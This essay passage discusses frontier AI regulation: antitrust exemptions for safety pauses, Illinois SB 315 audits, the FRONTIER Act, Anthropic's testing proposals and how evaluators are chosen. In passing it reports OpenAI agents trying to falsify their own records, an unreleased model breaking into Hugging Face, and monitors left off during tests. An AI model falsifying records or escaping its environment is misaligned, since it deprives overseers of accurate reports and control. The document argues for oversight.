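Open membership addresses a different complaint, that the leading companies have formed a club. Any developer that accepts the security rules should be able to join, see the standards and comment on them. Alaga and Schuett add that members shouldn't retaliate against companies that stay out. Open membership increases the risk of leaks, so a new member might get the test methods immediately but details of unpatched weaknesses only after passing a security check.

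### Could an exemption shelter a cartel?

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller companies worry an exemption would strengthen the largest developers. This would be a more serious problem than entrenchment through standards alone, because an exemption would remove one of the main legal defences against entrenchment.

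Even a sincere safety agreement could look much like a cartel to customers. Frontier developers spend heavily on each new model because they fear losing customers to a better one. If they all agree to wait six months, each can save some of that money and keep selling its current model. aicentral adds in *The “Safety” Cartel* that the companies share investors with their rivals. For example, Google's parent company owns part of Anthropic.

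A narrow exemption could deal with most of this. It would cover only pauses triggered by an independent evaluator's finding of a danger listed in advance, such as a model that can break out of its test environment and attack other companies. A government official would have to approve each pause and attend any meetings about it. The pause would end after perhaps 60 days unless the evaluator showed that the danger remained, and the government would publish the reasons for each pause. Ordinary competition law would still govern prices and customers.

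As another useful safeguard, the Law Reform Institute's draft lets the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise allow. Companies would be safe from triple damages for what they had done in good faith, but they would have to stop if the court ordered it.

The exemption should expire after two or three years unless Congress renews it. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts feared that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete or that were shaped by short-term politics. An expiry date helps with obsolete rules but could make the political problem worse, because companies would lobby at every renewal. It is still better than a permanent exemption, which companies could keep without seeking renewal.

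Supervision is the weakest part of the plan. The American testing institute is in poor shape, and a government in a dispute with one developer might approve pauses that suit that developer's competitors. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring a second evaluator to confirm the finding and letting any affected company appeal quickly to a court. An exemption would also allow companies to pause together but not require them to, so the least cautious developer could keep training.

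## Whether and how to require evaluation by law

A developer can refuse all outside evaluators without breaking any current American law, and refusing avoids most of the trouble that evaluation brings. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face attack, and the public then read that OpenAI's agents had tried to falsify their own records. A competitor with the same problem but no investigators would have avoided that publicity.

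A company that had not been evaluated would have no damaging report for a court to demand. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, warns that audit reports may also become "roadmaps for regulators". If a company invites evaluators and dislikes what they find, it can let the contract lapse.

Suppose hosting evaluators costs a company $50 million in expected lawsuits and lost sales, and earns it trust worth $20 million. The company will decline, even if the evaluation would have prevented $500 million of harm to other people. A law could change that decision, but only if it made refusing cost the company more than $30 million.

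### The case for waiting

Dario Amodei now wants mandatory testing, but he used to think it was too early. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and a law written too soon could have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He changed his mind in 2026, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how dangerous a model could be to computer security.

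The risks may be clearer now, but the tests are still immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of an OpenAI policy blueprint, arguing that the blueprint lists duties that must be met in sequence, without stating their prerequisites. If a law requires a test for dangerous autonomy before a good one exists, companies will meet the requirement by passing a bad test.

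TechNet, an industry group, made a similar complaint about auditors to Illinois legislators. It objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. He is probably right about checking a company's records and controls, but accounting firms can't easily supply people who know how to detect hidden goals in a model.

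Companies can also satisfy a legal requirement without becoming safer. Zvi, who writes the blog thezvi, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law while continuing to work from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a company as interested in safety as Anthropic does this, a less interested one could write a risk report that meets every legal requirement but gives readers very little information.

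A weak law might even do harm. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that it can legitimise existing industry practice and use up the political will for something stronger. Their example is Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and made audits optional, although many campaigners wanted to ban police use.

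The burden on small firms is a weaker objection. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel in December that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. That concern doesn't apply to an audit required only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though it may hold for rules on age verification, one of his examples.

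The other objections are serious, but they apply mostly to laws that make a model's release depend on passing a test. A law can require companies to give evaluators access and publish the results even without an agreed pass mark. Waiting to legislate won't by itself produce better evaluation methods. METR learned how to test a company's monitoring by doing it at Anthropic, and a requirement to admit evaluators would give more groups that chance.

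### What the rules require in December 2026

Sources disagree about whether any law already requires outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues say both the EU's Code of Practice and the Illinois law require it. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says New York also requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough.

No American law in force requires an outsider to test a frontier model. Illinois will require an outside audit of compliance from 2028. New York's law appears to require no audit. Cooley found no such duty when it compared the amended version with the Illinois law, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls the Illinois audit a first for a state AI law. The EU's code calls for outside testing, but companies choose whether to sign it. Vietnam requires independent testing of high-risk AI systems, according to Cooley,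 but its law isn't specifically about frontier developers.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | Federal FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Published July 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Signed July 2026; audits from January 2028 | A bill, now being rewritten |
| Who is covered | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Two tiers, set by revenue and spending on AI |
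| Outside check | Model evaluations, with exceptions | None required | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly audit, plus ongoing assessment of the largest developers |
| Who picks the evaluator | The company | The company, if it uses one | The company | The company, from a licensed list for the ongoing assessment |
| Guaranteed access | Adequate for the evaluation | None | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems |
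| Who sees the result | The EU's AI Office | The public sees a summary of any outside role | The public and the state see a redacted report | The government and the developer; the public sees the redacted yearly audit |
| What follows a failure | Possible fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Up to $1 million a day; the government can suspend a model |

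The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets them do it themselves. Developers can show compliance by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires them to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" carry out model evaluations (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). A signatory can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also gives companies a reason not to search hard. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so the duty doesn't apply to every large developer.

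California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. They must also describe how they use third parties and how far outsiders took part in assessing a new model, but the law doesn't require them to involve outsiders at all. The legislature removed an audit requirement that was in an earlier draft, and the law doesn't set a later date for audits to begin.

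### What Illinois will audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it, and the House passed it 110–0. Each company must publish a framework on catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. An auditor checks every year whether the company has complied with the act, including by following its own framework.

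The auditor doesn't have to test a model. Like California's law, the act only requires a company to describe in its framework how it approaches using third parties. A developer could write that it brings in outside testers when appropriate, never judge it appropriate, and probably still pass the audit. Developers also have a reason to promise little, because the state can fine them for breaking a strict framework but not for following a lax one.

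The audit could still expose a mistake like OpenAI's in July. If a company had promised in its framework that monitors would cover all internal agents, the auditor would have to report that the monitors had been off during the riskiest tests. But an annual audit could easily come months after the damage.

The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain each redaction as far as secrecy allows. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency are also guaranteed only a redacted copy, and would need some other legal power to find out whether the company had removed too much.

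A company that refuses an audit faces a penalty of at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. In the example above, where refusing was worth $30 million, the company would refuse and pay the fine. Real companies also care about being seen to break the law, so most will probably comply, but the penalties are small for a business with at least $500 million in revenue.

### The FRONTIER Act

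Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a much stronger bill in Congress on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly compliance audit from any frontier developer that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The spending test would cover a start-up with rich investors but few customers, which the Illinois revenue threshold would miss.

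Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an independent verifier, licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess the developer continuously, including its internal use of models, and report at least every six months. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The report would also have to describe any material limit on the verifier's access.

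The bill's standard for the verifier to apply is less convincing. It treats a model as adequately safe if its risks have been mitigated enough that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, and speeds up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives. The expected number of deaths is 100, so the model passes. Many people would reject that trade-off, and nobody can estimate such a probability reliably. The standard also lets the developer of a more useful model take bigger risks.

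A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with a hearing and an appeal to the courts. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This limit would have mattered in June 2026, when the government used export controls against Anthropic's models after a private complaint.

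The penalties are also large enough to matter. A developer that refused a verifier could owe up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, far more than the $30 million in the example.

The bill's main political problem has been preemption, the overriding of state law. The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on auditing, risk transparency or incident reporting in this area, and was aimed at laws like Illinois's. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a revised outline in November under which stronger state laws would survive, but the full text wasn't public by the end of that month.

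Congress is unlikely to pass the bill before its session ends in early January, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what the party will do about AI and think the states may move faster. President Trump could also veto a bill, and his administration set up a task force a year ago to challenge state AI laws in court.

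### Anthropic's proposals

In June 2026, Amodei proposed that every model above a certain amount of training computing should undergo testing by a qualified third party. The tests would cover four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other three

If a model looked too dangerous, the government could "block or deter" its release. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights and report incidents promptly.

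Amodei compares mandatory testing to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft before they carry passengers. He would let either a government agency or private groups under government inspection do the testing. But the aviation agency had left much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two of the aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. Private testers would have to be more independent of AI developers than those employees were of Boeing.

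The proposal went further than anything Congress was then seriously considering, according to Axios. But it focused on the release of models, and a month later an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face.

Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, covers that gap. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its five principles for legislation:

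1. Companies assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Evaluators work inside companies with employee-like access.
4. Companies wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
5. Companies meet set safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

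Government agencies or government-licensed private organisations would do the testing, according to HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The government's power to block would now extend to training and internal use, under a defined administrative process. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the law.

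The 60-day waiting period could help evaluators a lot. SecureBio apparently had only four business days with Astra, and the 60 days would come before a model had helped to build anything else. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has adopted its own version, but for only 14 days and as an experiment. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. A company that wants the law to require 60 days could reasonably try 60 days itself, though it would then fall behind competitors that didn't wait.

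HotAir, a conservative site, claims that the plan's licensed testers would all belong to a network that Anthropic and its associates control. That is an exaggeration, since government agencies could do the testing. But Congress would have to decide how independent a licensed tester must be, and a strict rule could exclude good evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require applicants to show that they are independent of the AI industry, which might be hard for METR because it relies on companies for free computing.

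Zvi supports the principles but doubts that mandatory tests and audits would constrain developers much. The large developers already test their models and use some outside testers, so a law that only required this would change little. He wants Anthropic to explain what would make the tests hard to game. This is the best objection to the plan, and Amodei doesn't answer it in his outline.

Representative Greg Casar thinks the plan is too weak for another reason. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such AI first. A ban would still require evaluators to determine which models were too powerful.

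### The Manchester Compact

National laws also leave out developers in other countries. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

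The plan doesn't yet specify who would make the checks or what they could see. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee called for in September. That could delay the bill for a long time, because the G20 includes both the United States and China. Meanwhile, Britain could require developers to give its AI Security Institute the access it now gets by agreement, which would give other countries a working example.

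### Licensing, assigning or letting companies choose

A legal requirement still leaves open who picks the evaluator. Illinois lets the company choose any competent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. This is the easiest rule to start with because it needs no new agency, but a company can choose the most lenient evaluator that meets the legal minimum.

Licensing raises that minimum. Under the FRONTIER Act, each applicant would submit its own methods for approval, and the government could revoke its licence if those methods became obsolete. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, prefers this to writing technical standards into law, because methods can change without a new act of Congress. An evaluator could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and recommended a proper fix. That gives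 evaluators a good reason to be strict, though some may list every conceivable fault to protect themselves.

Licensing doesn't stop a company from choosing the most lenient licensed evaluator. The state could prevent that by assigning evaluators to companies, as Gujarat did with its pollution auditors, or by doing the testing itself. A 2025 Senate bill takes the second approach and would make developers submit their models to a Department of Energy programme (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Too few groups are qualified yet for assignment to work well, and the American government's testers are short of money.

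Combining these approaches would probably work better than using any one alone. Suppose five licensed evaluators would miss a serious fault 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. A company that can identify the most lenient evaluator will choose it, and the fault will have a 50% chance of going unnoticed. If the regulator instead assigns one of the five at random, the average chance is 30%. If the company chooses one evaluator and the regulator picks a second at random from the other four, the chance that both miss the fault is 50% × 25%, or 12.5%, provided their errors are independent.

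To limit the cost, the second team could repeat only the most important parts of the work. The company would keep an evaluator that knows its systems, and it would know that someone else might check the result. The law should require the second team to be chosen at random from the groups without a conflict of interest, so that officials can't send the harshest team to a company the White House dislikes.
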